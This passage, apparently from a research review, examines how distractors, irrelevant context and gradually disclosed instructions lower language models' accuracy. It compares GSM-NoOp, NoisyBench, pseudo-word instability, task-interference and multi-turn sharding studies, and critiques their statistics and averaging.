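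Codex could usually solve the altered problems. Its accuracy on them rose from 72.4% with a single answer to 88.1% when it answered each problem 20 times and the majority answer counted. The same procedure gave 96.0% on the original problems. A line in the prompt telling Codex it could ignore irrelevant information raised the single-answer score to 77.8%. Shi and colleagues also cite psychological studies in which irrelevant information lowered the accuracy of some children and adults.

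### Irrelevant detail or ambiguous hint?

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, wrote distractors that sound more relevant. Their best-known example asks how many kiwis Oliver has if he picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

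The team called the dataset GSM-NoOp, after the programming term for an instruction that does nothing. Accuracy fell for every model they tested. It fell by over 65% for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, and substantially for o1-preview, one of the strongest models at the time. Another common mistake was to treat any mention of a discount as a multiplication. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models match patterns from their training data and don't reason formally.

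Chance can't explain drops that large, but it may explain some of the other evidence for this conclusion. When the team changed only names and numbers, the best and worst scores of Google's Gemma 2 9B across 50 versions of a 100-question test differed by a little over 12 points. The team treats this gap as a sign of fragile reasoning, but the standard error on a test of that size is about 4 points, so the highest and lowest of 50 scores could easily be 12 points apart by chance.

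It is also debatable whether the clause about small kiwis is irrelevant. Small kiwis are still kiwis, so the problem, read literally, has one answer, 190. But people who write school problems rarely include a number that the solution doesn't need, and the word "but" suggests that the five small kiwis are an exception. A pupil who subtracted them might be following the conventions of school problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues similarly suggest that the models' training data may have included problems of this form in which subtraction was correct.

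In the first of two relevant follow-up experiments, the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same problem, none with the extra clause, followed by the version that had it. Most of the models shown hardly improved, although some weaker ones did much better. The team expected the examples to make clear that the clause was irrelevant. The examples might equally have made the clause seem relevant, because a detail that appears only in the ninth version looks as if it was put there for a reason.

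The second experiment, which is more informative, used eight other GSM-NoOp problems as examples, all with solutions that ignored the extra clause. If the models had failed only because the problems were ambiguous, these examples should have helped, yet Llama 3 8B did no better than before and Phi-3 did slightly worse. But both models are small, and Shi and colleagues had more success with a similar method. A worked example that contained a distractor raised Codex's accuracy from 72.4% to 76.8%. Ambiguity still seems unlikely to explain the whole fall in accuracy on GSM-NoOp, but it could explain some of it. Testing people on the same problems, as Jia and Liang did with their own distractors in 2017, would show how much.

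Generating problems with a program avoids much of this dispute. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built GSM-DC, which generates each problem from a graph of reasoning steps and adds distractors under precise control. Irrelevant material affected both the steps models chose and the accuracy of their arithmetic. The soap problem shows the same two kinds of error.

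A model can also overlook information that it needs. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) generated word problems in which people give away, eat or swap apples, then shuffled in statements about other people, such as one person being generous and liking to share food. Models sometimes missed an essential statement when irrelevant ones surrounded it. Adding statements also makes a problem longer, so the added length may have caused some of these errors.

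### NoisyBench and its fall of 80%

Maths problems with one extra sentence are a long way from what an assistant reads at work, which may include search results, documents and old conversations. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, built NoisyBench to test these conditions. It takes 2,766 questions from 11 existing datasets, covering question answering from retrieved documents, reasoning, alignment (such as social bias) and the use of tools. Each question appears in four conditions:

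- **Clean:** the question has no distractor.
- **Random documents:** the distractor comes from a sample of 100 unrelated documents.
- **Random chat history:** the distractor comes from a sample of 20 real conversations between users and a chatbot.
- **Hard negatives:** the distractor resembles the question.

For the retrieval tasks, the hard negatives were passages from the original datasets. For the reasoning and alignment tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them. A language model then checked that each one neither changed the question nor revealed the answer. This check removed 2.7% of the samples, a small share for an automatic process given how many faulty examples people found in Adversarial GLUE. Lee and colleagues also describe the hard negatives for GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, as "conflicting", and a passage that contradicts information needed to answer the question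 is misleading, which is worse than irrelevant.

The paper's summary reports a fall of up to 80% in "state-of-the-art models". That figure comes from one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with hard negatives. It also depends on the type of average. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which for n scores x₁ to xₙ is

n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ).

A score close to zero has an enormous reciprocal, so one very bad result can pull the whole average down. The 8B model's harmonic mean dropped from 32.4 to 6.3, or 80.6%. For an ordinary arithmetic mean, the same 11 scores are added up and divided by 11. With subtotals for retrieval, reasoning, alignment and tool use, in that order, this gives

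clean: (169.0 + 88.2 + 229.8 + 46.2) / 11 = 48.5

hard negatives: (55.2 + 63.7 + 153.0 + 22.8) / 11 = 26.8

fall: (48.5 − 26.8) / 48.5 = 45%.

Most of the difference comes from the score of 0.8 on TauBench Retail, in which the model acts as a customer-service agent for a shop. The reciprocal of that score, 1.25, makes up 72% of the sum of all 11 reciprocals. The model already scored only 10.2 on this task in the clean condition. Without TauBench Retail, the harmonic mean falls by only 51%.

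A loss of 45% is still severe, but the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro are more informative about strong models, since it was the best of the seven in the clean condition. The table gives eight of Gemini's 11 scores and both kinds of average over all 11.

| Task | Clean | Random documents | Random chat history | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SealQA (retrieval) | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.8 | 64.0 |
| MultihopRAG (retrieval) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
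| BBEH-Mini (logical reasoning) | 70.2 | 66.3 | 58.5 | 35.2 |
| AIME25 (competition maths) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Survival Instinct (alignment) | 84.4 | 79.3 | 53.7 | 82.5 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| TauBench Retail (tool use) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| Harmonic mean of all 11 | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Arithmetic mean of all 11 | 80.2 | 74.2 | 67.3 | 57.0 |

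Gemini 2.5 Pro's arithmetic mean score fell by 8% with random documents, 16% with random chat history and 29% with hard negatives. The losses varied widely between tasks. Hard negatives lowered its score by 51 points on MultihopRAG and by less than 2 on SealQA, although both tasks involve retrieval. On AIME25, it lost 4 to 6 points, which is one or two of the 30 problems and could be due to chance.

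Random chat history lowered the harmonic mean more than random documents did for four of the seven models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's losses were concentrated in a few tasks. Its score nearly halved on TauBench Retail and fell 31 points on Survival Instinct, a test for signs of self-preservation.

In Lee and colleagues' results table, random distractors lowered BBQ scores from 94.0% to between 84% and 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 93.0% to between 85% and 87% for DeepSeek-R1. Lee and colleagues say that random distractors alone can make models misaligned, but they cite falls to 60.5% for Gemini and 33.7% for DeepSeek, which are the table's scores for hard negatives. The Survival Instinct result supports their claim better.

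To test whether similarity to the question lowers accuracy, the team measured how close each distractor was in meaning to its question and sorted the pairs into five groups by similarity. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models generated more reasoning tokens. This fits the GSM-IC finding that on-topic sentences distract more. However, the groups mix all three types of distractor, and the most similar group probably consists largely of hard negatives, which differ from random text in more than their topic.

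In another experiment, the models used a workflow with tools such as a document retriever and a calculator. The workflow raised scores on clean prompts, but with any of the three distractors the models did worse than they had without the tools. Lee and colleagues attribute the lower scores partly to errors that carry over from one planning step to the next. They also tried to train models to resist distractors, and some methods worked better than others.

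### Stable averages, unstable answers

Six months after NoisyBench, Zhang and colleagues published the pseudo-word experiment used earlier as an example of estimating a noise floor. It used ten texts, each containing 10,000 tokens of strings such as "grfogdm". Eight models answered every question 20 times with one of these texts in the prompt and 20 times without. The questions came from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many academic fields). To keep reasoning tokens from affecting the result, the team turned reasoning off or set it as low as each model allowed.

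Average accuracy changed by less than a point in 21 of the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, and GPT-5.5's never changed by more than 0.9 points. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA when meaningless text was added to the prompt.

Results on individual questions changed much more than the averages suggest. The table shows the GPQA results for six of the models. INS is the average size of the change per question, and WTD is the average loss on the worst-affected tenth of questions, both with the noise floor subtracted.

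| Model | Accuracy without text | Change with text | INS | WTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8 | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1 | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0 | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.4 | −2.1 | 1.2 | 8.5 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 50.7 | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2 | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the highest INS in the study, 13.6%, and Mistral Large 3 had the highest WTD, 53.2%. Gemini's changes were mostly improvements, while Mistral's were more often losses. On Mistral's worst 19 GPQA questions, the chance of a right answer dropped by about half. For most models, the change was concentrated in a few questions. The tenth of questions that improved most and the tenth that deteriorated most accounted for 88.3% of all change.

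Some of the affected questions are very easy. Asked for 22 / 2 + 9, GPT-5.4 got 20 without the pseudo-words, but with them it wrote that 11 + 9 = 19. Even without them, it first named the option "19" and corrected itself in its explanation, so it was probably unreliable on this question anyway. The opposite happened on a question about which of several vowels lacks a vertical axis of symmetry. GPT-5.4 chose Z, which isn't a vowel, when the prompt was clean, and correctly chose E after 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words.

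Ambiguous questions may explain part of the GSM-NoOp result, but they don't explain these changes. Zhang and colleagues had three models flag unclear or incomplete questions, and the number of flags was unrelated to how much GPT-5.4's accuracy changed. Accuracy tended to change more on questions that GPT-5.4 answered inconsistently in the clean condition (a correlation of 0.21), but this inconsistency didn't predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

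The affected questions also differ from model to model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes in accuracy on each question was 0.00. Two models' lists of the 50 questions (out of 500) on which accuracy fell most shared about eight questions on average, compared with the five expected by chance. Noise can't explain such a low correlation, because when one model's data were repeatedly split in half, the halves agreed well. A developer therefore can't use the questions that are fragile for one model to predict where another will fail.

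### Type and length of text, and reasoning effort

Pseudo-words are an unnatural distractor, so Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with random real tokens, random web pages and 20 earlier turns of the model answering other questions from the same benchmark. All three caused instability. The earlier questions and answers produced the highest INS on both benchmarks, probably because they look most like the task. Pseudo-words produced the highest WTD on MMLU-Pro but the lowest on SimpleQA, so no type of text was the most harmful by both measures on both benchmarks. The different texts affected the same questions to some extent, with average correlations of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro and 0.24 on SimpleQA.

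Ten tokens of pseudo-words were enough to cause measurable instability on MMLU-Pro. Longer text generally increased the instability, up to a point that depended on the model. GPT-5.4's WTD kept rising up to 10,000 tokens, whereas GPT-5.5's levelled off after 100. Length also changed which questions were affected, so a test with short text is a poor guide to which answers a long prompt will change. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens correlated at 0.59 with those caused by 100, but at only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000.

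Raising GPT-5.4 from no reasoning to low reasoning effort sharply reduced both INS and WTD, to nearly the level of GPT-5.5. Going from medium to high effort did not reduce WTD further. At high effort GPT-5.4 made almost no calculation errors, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. When the prompt asked GPT-4.1, which has no reasoning mode, to think step by step, its WTD fell from 19.7% to 6.4% on MMLU-Pro and from 11.8% to 7.6% on SimpleQA. The improvement was smaller on SimpleQA, perhaps because working through a problem doesn't supply a missing fact.

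This seems to conflict with NoisyBench, where Lee and colleagues found that accuracy was lowest where models used the most reasoning tokens, and concluded that more reasoning makes distraction worse. But they only measured how long the models reasoned, and a confusing distractor can cause both long reasoning and a wrong answer without the reasoning causing the error. Zhang and colleagues controlled the amount of reasoning, which gives better evidence of its effect, but they did so only with meaningless text. A distractor similar to the question might still lead a model to reason about it.

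More accurate models aren't always more stable. Zhang and colleagues followed the open model OLMo 3 through its training and found that instability appeared as its accuracy grew. Fine-tuning on example answers then barely changed its accuracy but made it considerably less stable. Two other open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 12B, also became less stable after this later training. Gemma's WTD rose from 24.5% to 40.7%, while its accuracy rose from 58.5% to 78.5%.

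### Why the two studies seem to disagree

NoisyBench reports losses of up to 80% and *The Illusion of Robustness* reports almost none, but they measured different things. Most importantly, NoisyBench's largest losses mostly come from hard negatives, a type of distractor that *The Illusion of Robustness* doesn't test. The fairest comparison is between NoisyBench's random documents and the pseudo-words in *The Illusion of Robustness*. Both studies tested gpt-oss-120b on GPQA, where random documents lowered its score by 2.9 points (from 78.2 to 75.3) and pseudo-words lowered it by 2.1 points. The studies differed in reasoning effort and scoring, so the close match may be partly luck, but there is no sign of a contradiction.

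The tasks differ too. Zhang and colleagues used standalone questions, which a model can answer from the question and its training alone. In NoisyBench's retrieval tasks, a model must find the relevant passages among others, and in TauBench it must carry out a series of actions. Irrelevant text has more chances to cause mistakes in these tasks, and a mistake at one step can make later steps fail. The models in NoisyBench are also older, and three of the seven have 30 billion parameters or fewer. These three fell the most with hard negatives, by 40% to 81% by the harmonic mean, compared with 30% to 38% for the other four.

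The two papers also average their results differently, which widens the gap between them. NoisyBench reports relative falls in a harmonic mean, which exaggerates a collapse on one task. *The Illusion of Robustness* reports percentage-point changes for each benchmark, where gains on some questions can offset losses on others.

The scoring of repeated answers can instead hide the damage distractors do. For most datasets, NoisyBench uses pass@k, usually with k set to 8, so a question counts as solved if any of the eight answers is right. If distractors reduce a model's chance of answering a question correctly from 80% to 50%, its pass@8 stays above 99%. NoisyBench could therefore miss much of the instability that Zhang and colleagues measured. A large fall in pass@8 means that the model no longer finds the right answer to many questions even in eight attempts. NoisyBench also has no estimate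 of the noise floor, which makes a fall of three points hard to interpret but matters little for a fall of 50.

NoisyBench is good evidence that text resembling the task can badly mislead reasoning models from 2025, especially when they work with documents or tools. Its 80% figure shouldn't be used to describe strong models. *The Illusion of Robustness* shows that individual answers can change even when the average doesn't, and its repeated trials make chance an unlikely explanation. Neither study shows how well newer models such as GPT-5.5 handle hard negatives. Testing that would require combining NoisyBench's distractors with the later study's repeated trials and noise floor.

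## Does an earlier conversation change the answer to a new question?

An earlier conversation can change the answer, and how much depends on what the conversation contains. In the main study of unrelated conversation, most changes in accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. Accuracy falls much further when a user gives the details of one task bit by bit, even though the model has all of them by the end.

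Three tests are easy to confuse. Suppose the problem is how long Jay needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. He gains 12 an hour, so the answer is five hours. In a task-switch test, the user asks the model to label some film reviews before giving it this problem. In a repetition test, the user states the whole problem more than once. In a gradual-disclosure test, the user first asks how long Jay will need, then supplies the numbers over the next few messages.

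The model doesn't need the film reviews or the repeats to answer, so it should respond as it would in a fresh conversation. With gradual disclosure, the early messages leave out information that the answer depends on, and a good assistant would ask for it or wait. Accuracy may then fall because the model handles missing information badly, even if extra dialogue is harmless. The model doesn't need the random chat histories in NoisyBench either, so those results belong with the task-switch tests.

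### A new task after unrelated turns

*LLM Task Interference* (Gupta, Sheth and colleagues, 2024) built conversations from five datasets: news articles to summarise, questions about tweets, film reviews to label as positive or negative, and multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra and on human ageing. Each conversation opens with requests from one dataset (six requests in the main results), each followed by the correct answer as if the model had given it. The next message comes from a different dataset.

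The team's measure of sensitivity is

τ = average of log [ P(r\* | u) / P(r\* | u, h) ],

where u is the new request, h is the history and r\* is the answer the model gives without the history. If τ is zero, the history leaves that answer as likely as before. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, τ was 9.91 on algebra after film reviews, which means that its original answer became about 20,000 times less likely (e^9.91). But r\* is a complete text, and its probability can collapse when only the wording changes. Llama's τ was higher still, at 31.51, when the earlier questions were also about algebra, yet its accuracy fell by only 1.4%. A high τ is therefore a sign of change and not necessarily of harm.

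The accuracy results for algebra look worse than they are, because they are percentages of small numbers.

| Model | Right without history (of 99) | After summaries | After film reviews | After tweet questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31 | −10.4% | +1.8% | −14.1% |
| GPT-4 | 58 | −7.6% | −9.2% | −7.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 28 | −19.3% | −13.1% | −12.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 21 | −22.6% | +12.2% | −8.5% |

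Mistral's fall of 22.6% is about five questions. Guessing among the four options would get about 25 right, and Mistral started below that, with Llama just above it. Only GPT-4 clearly did better than guessing on the algebra questions, and it got four or five fewer right after the switch. The choice of earlier turns also matters. The main results show GPT-3.5 losing 14.1% after tweet questions, but an appendix reports a gain of 6.5%, probably because the two figures use different samples of history. When the new task was to label film reviews, with over 1,000 test items, 11 of the 12 switches changed accuracy by less than 3%.

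Scoring may also explain some of the losses. After a switch, GPT-3.5 and Mistral more often answered multiple-choice questions in a form that the scoring program couldn't read. Some scores improved, including GPT-4's score on tweet questions, which rose by 25.6% after film reviews. The one-word labels in the history may have led it to give short answers like those in the answer key.

Gupta and colleagues also gave the two open models histories of random dialogue to test whether any unrelated conversation would have the same effect. Accuracy changed on algebra, most of all for Llama, but not on film reviews. The team concludes that the change of task does more harm than the presence of unrelated text. Llama's algebra results suggest the opposite, but 99 questions are too few to settle the matter.

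Nobody seems to have repeated this test directly on current models. The closest result is from the pseudo-word study, where 20 earlier turns of other benchmark questions made GPT-5.4's answers to individual questions unstable. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, studied real conversations using GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models. In these conversations, 36.4% of user turns needed nothing from the earlier conversation. Deleting all the history made answers much worse overall, since most turns needed some of it. But replacing each earlier model reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better answers than keeping it in full, according to a GPT-5 judge. This suggests long histories can still make answers worse, though the comparison mixes related and unrelated turns.

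### One task in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) made gradual disclosure a standard test in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into short pieces called shards. The snowball problem, one of their examples, has five shards: the question, Jay's preparation for a snowball fight with his sister, how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants, and how fast they melt. The first shard always states the goal, and the others must make sense in any order.

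GPT-4o proposed the shards. The team then ran each instruction ten times whole, ten times as a bulleted list of shards and ten times as a shuffled list. They kept an instruction only if both lists scored at least 80% as high as the original. Two authors then reviewed each remaining instruction.

GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. It sees all the shards and reveals at most one per turn, choosing the one that best fits the conversation so far and rewording it. Nobody tells the tested model that more details will follow. The conversation ends when the model gives a right answer or the shards run out. On tasks marked right or wrong, the model can therefore make several attempts, compared with one when it gets the whole instruction at once.

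The team ran 600 instructions ten times each on 15 models. On average, scores fell by 39% when the shards came one at a time. When all the shards came in one message, models kept 95.1% of their original score. That figure is partly a product of the 80% filter, but it confirms that the shards contain enough information to solve the tasks. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much as the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models tested, had these scores:

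| Task | Whole instruction | All shards at once | One shard per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
| Calls to outside software | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Captions for tables | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| School maths | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Summaries with citations | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

The number of turns seems to matter little. In a smaller experiment, the team split 31 instructions into two to eight shards, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already did much worse with two. But neither model lost accuracy when translating a German document that arrived two sentences at a time. A new sentence doesn't change the translation of the earlier ones, whereas learning that snowballs melt changes the whole answer to the problem about Jay.

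### Lower ability or less reliability?

Laban and colleagues divide the loss into two parts. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's scores over ten runs of the same instruction, a near-best case. Unreliability is the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles:

A = P₉₀(S) and U = P₉₀(S) − P₁₀(S).

When models received an instruction one shard per turn, their aptitude fell by 16% on average and their unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same instruction typically scored about 50 points apart.

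The split between aptitude and unreliability shows that models could still solve most of the tasks in some runs. Starting again is therefore worthwhile, and the team advises users to do so with all the details in one message. The split doesn't show that randomness caused the loss. On a task marked right or wrong, a model that succeeds in six runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. If a model's chance of success fell from 95% to 60% on every question, for whatever reason, aptitude would barely change and unreliability would rise steeply.

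Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the models reliable when they received an instruction in parts. When GPT-4o received the whole instruction at once, a temperature of zero cut its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. When each turn gave only one part of the instruction, unreliability stayed at about 30 for both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. The small differences that remain at temperature zero can grow with each turn.

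### Does repeating the details help?

The team also tried two ways of repeating the shards. In one, called Recap, the user restates everything in a final message. In the other, Snowball, every message repeats all the shards so far and adds a new one. These are the average scores on the four tasks marked right or wrong:

| Model | Whole instruction | All shards at once | One shard per turn | Snowball | Recap |
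|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

Recap recovered about half of the loss and Snowball between a fifth and a third. But Recap is less practical, because an assistant can't identify the last message in advance.

The Recap scores are the study's closest test of redundant dialogue. The final message contains all the information in the single message with all the shards, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower and GPT-4o-mini 18 points lower. Only the conversation before that message can account for the difference. But Recap doesn't test repetition alone, because the model had already replied several times without all the details.

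### Newer models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the comparison on five models, two of them recent. Averaged over the same six kinds of task, scores fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with whole instructions, but GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell the least.

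These figures suggest that newer models have improved but still have the problem. Comparing them with the 2025 results would exaggerate the improvement. Both studies tested GPT-4o, which lost an average of about 28 points in the earlier one, so at least part of the difference between the studies comes from how they ran the test. Li and colleagues also used a single run at temperature zero, so their results don't show how much any one conversation would vary.

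### Is the simulated user realistic?

Laban and colleagues inspected 200 of their conversations by hand and found that the simulator's mistakes had disadvantaged the tested model in less than 2% of them. That shows the simulator follows its rules, but a real user might behave differently.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, object that the simulated user never corrects a wrong assumption. If a model says that Jay needs three hours, a real person might reply that it has left out the melting. The simulated user only mentions that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, and the model may treat the lack of correction as approval. They consider guessing early a reasonable habit in a model trained to be helpful, and attribute the failure to how the model interprets the user.

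They also argue that larger models can't fix the problem, because the user's messages leave out information needed to identify the task. This is less convincing, because the model has every shard by the last turn, and it gets nearly full marks when given the same shards in one message. They also cite a constant loss of about 60% across models, but in the 2025 results the models kept about 60% of their scores and lost about 40%.

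Laban and colleagues think their simulation is, if anything, too easy, since real users may never supply all the details. They cite an experiment in which people relaying a complete task through a chat left something out about two-thirds of the time. Huang and colleagues object that real users change the subject and ask self-contained questions, and a test made only of shards includes neither.

Later studies have varied the simulated user. *MAIGO* (2026) uses a DeepSeek model as the user, and *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) adds simulated users who propose changes and then accept or reject them. None of these studies gives the same tasks to real users, which would be the best way to test whether the simulation overstates the loss.

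### Length, earlier replies or early guesses

Models might score lower in a conversation than on a single message because a conversation is longer. Li and colleagues tested this by replaying finished conversations with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by the word "Acknowledged," either written once or repeated to match the length of the original reply. On 264 conversations, the short replacements raised the average score by 6.9 points and the long ones by 6.8. Length alone therefore doesn't explain the lower scores in conversations of this size, although a single repeated word may be easier to ignore than varied text.

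Huang and colleagues ran a similar control, but it provides weaker evidence. In one of their examples, a user asks for code that plots data with one method and later asks for a different method, and the model wrongly keeps a setting from the first. A model acting as judge found carry-over of this general kind in 14.3% of GPT-5.2's turns. When the team replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the carry-over disappeared in all 96 cases they retested. This result was almost guaranteed, because the replacement removed the material that had been carried over.

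There is better evidence that a model's own earlier replies make its answers worse. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave three models the same maths problems in shards, with and without the models' earlier replies. GPT-4o-mini solved 33 of 48 problems with its replies in the conversation and 43 without them. Mistral 7B solved 3 with them and 17 without. Llama 4 Scout solved 41 with them and 46 without, a difference that chance could explain. Şenol points out that removing the replies also shortens the prompt and moves the user's messages closer together.

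Across all their tasks, Li and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Replacing every earlier reply with the short placeholder raised scores by 2.7 points on average, about a seventh of the average loss from gradual disclosure. Scores rose by 22.3 points on calls to outside software but fell by 13.3 points on code. Replacing earlier replies can hurt scores because they sometimes contain useful work. The simulated user also adapts each message to the model's last reply, so a user's answer such as "yes" loses its meaning when the model's question is removed.

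Many individual results changed in both directions, which the average does not show. On tasks marked right or wrong, 303 of 595 failures became successes with the placeholders, and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. Some of these results would probably have changed anyway, but the study did not rerun the unedited conversations to measure how many.

The same gap weakens a further experiment, which replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result. Each conversation had about six chances to improve, and on right-or-wrong tasks every conversation started with a score of zero, so its score could not fall.

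A long task can also go wrong because errors build up. Şenol had three older models track a changing quantity, such as a budget or a warehouse's stock, over 100 turns of equal difficulty. With the full conversation in the prompt, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns. Replacing the conversation with a correct summary of the current state raised accuracy by 52 to 59 points. This works as a remedy, but the summary removed the old replies, shortened the prompt and corrected any mistakes all at once, so the test can't identify what caused the decline.

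Laban and colleagues emphasise early guesses as the explanation. Someone who knows only Jay's rate and target would say three hours, and a model that has written this down may not fully revise it later. On code and maths, conversations in which the model first tried to answer in the first fifth of the turns averaged 30.9, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. This is only a correlation, and some instructions may both invite an early guess and be harder to solve.

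Models sometimes ask for clarification instead of guessing. In a version of the test with document retrieval, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) counted answer attempts in 44.2% of the model's turns and requests for clarification in 40.7%. In Şenol's test, Mistral tended to keep asking for more information even after the last shard had arrived when its earlier requests were in the prompt. A direct test of early guessing would use the same instructions but make a model answer at once in half of the conversations and wait in the other half.

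## Why does irrelevant text change answers, and what reduces the effect?

Nobody has fully explained why irrelevant text changes answers. A 2026 study found that reasoning models check their work less when the prompt contains irrelevant text. Another study traced part of the lost accuracy in small models to a few components that pass information between words. Both accounts could be true, since one describes what a model writes and the other describes the calculation behind it, but no experiment has connected them. The surest remedy is to keep irrelevant text out of the prompt, which requires a way to recognise it.

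### Models stop checking sooner

Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five reasoning models the same problems in four settings. In the first, the model received only the problem. In the others, the problem came after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, as the second turn of a conversation that began with a different problem, or in the same message as another problem that the model also had to solve. The prompt labelled the plays "old data" so that models would not look for a use for them.

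The table shows accuracy in per cent, with the average number of reasoning tokens in brackets. It covers all five models on IMOAnswerBench, a set of 400 Olympiad-level maths problems, and two of the models on GPQA-Diamond, a selection of 198 GPQA questions. For paired problems, the token count is half the total.

| Model and test | Alone | After Shakespeare | Second turn | Paired with another problem |
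|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, Olympiad | 74.5 (28,771) | 67.8 (16,415) | 67.0 (17,404) | 62.4 (20,165) |
| Gemma 4 31B, Olympiad | 72.7 (9,240) | 67.0 (6,252) | 71.0 (7,530) | 52.8 (5,635) |
| gpt-oss-120b, Olympiad | 73.8 (24,180) | 64.0 (11,876) | 69.3 (19,831) | 64.0 (17,408) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Olympiad | 82.8 (23,090) | 80.3 (19,879) | 82.5 (21,693) | 67.0 (13,653) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, Olympiad | 74.8 (29,615) | 70.8 (23,380) | 72.8 (30,421) | 65.0 (19,630) |
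| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA | 78.3 (10,762) | 57.6 (3,711) | 72.5 (4,476) | 64.0 (7,466) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GPQA | 89.6 (12,927) | 89.6 (10,922) | 88.7 (3,334) | 89.4 (7,918) |

Reasoning became shorter in almost every case. With 400 problems and accuracy near 75%, two identical runs can easily differ by 3 points, so chance could explain the small accuracy losses of Gemini 3 Flash and perhaps Kimi K2 after Shakespeare. Chance is an unlikely explanation for gpt-oss-120b's loss of 9.8 points or Qwen3.5-27B's loss of 6.7. Pairing problems caused the largest losses on the Olympiad problems, but a second problem isn't a distractor, because the model has to solve it.

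The plays don't seem to confuse the models. When Rodionov and colleagues read the reasoning of an older model, Qwen3-32B, they found only brief remarks about the plays. In one example, the reasoning considered whether a maths problem came from *Coriolanus*, ruled this out, and continued with the problem. Text on the same subject as the problems had the same effect as Shakespeare. With Olympiad lemmas and proofs in the prompt, Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.0% and gpt-oss-120b scored 63.5%.

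Most of the missing reasoning would have come after the model first stated an answer. On MATH-500, a set of 500 easier competition problems, Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning shrank from 4,689 tokens to 2,545 with the plays. It first stated a candidate answer after 574 tokens without the plays and after 516 with them, so only 58 of the 2,144 missing tokens came before that point. The rest would have been mostly checking.

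A resampling test shows that the text in the prompt affects when Qwen3-32B stops reasoning. Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that the model had generated with Shakespeare in the prompt, cut off the last 64 tokens, and had it generate 64 new ones. They kept the reasoning before the cut the same and varied only the amount of Shakespeare before the problem. The model finished its reasoning within the new tokens in 46% of cases with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare, compared with 26% with 128 tokens and 21% with none. When asked how many divisors 196 has, the model settled on 9 and then began another check without Shakespeare in the prompt, but gave 9 as its final answer with 16,000 tokens of it.

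The result varies between models. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rates were 11.0% with the plays and 3.1% without. For Gemma 4 31B, the rate was 16.1% in both cases, but replacing the plays with an earlier conversation turn raised it to 32.9%.

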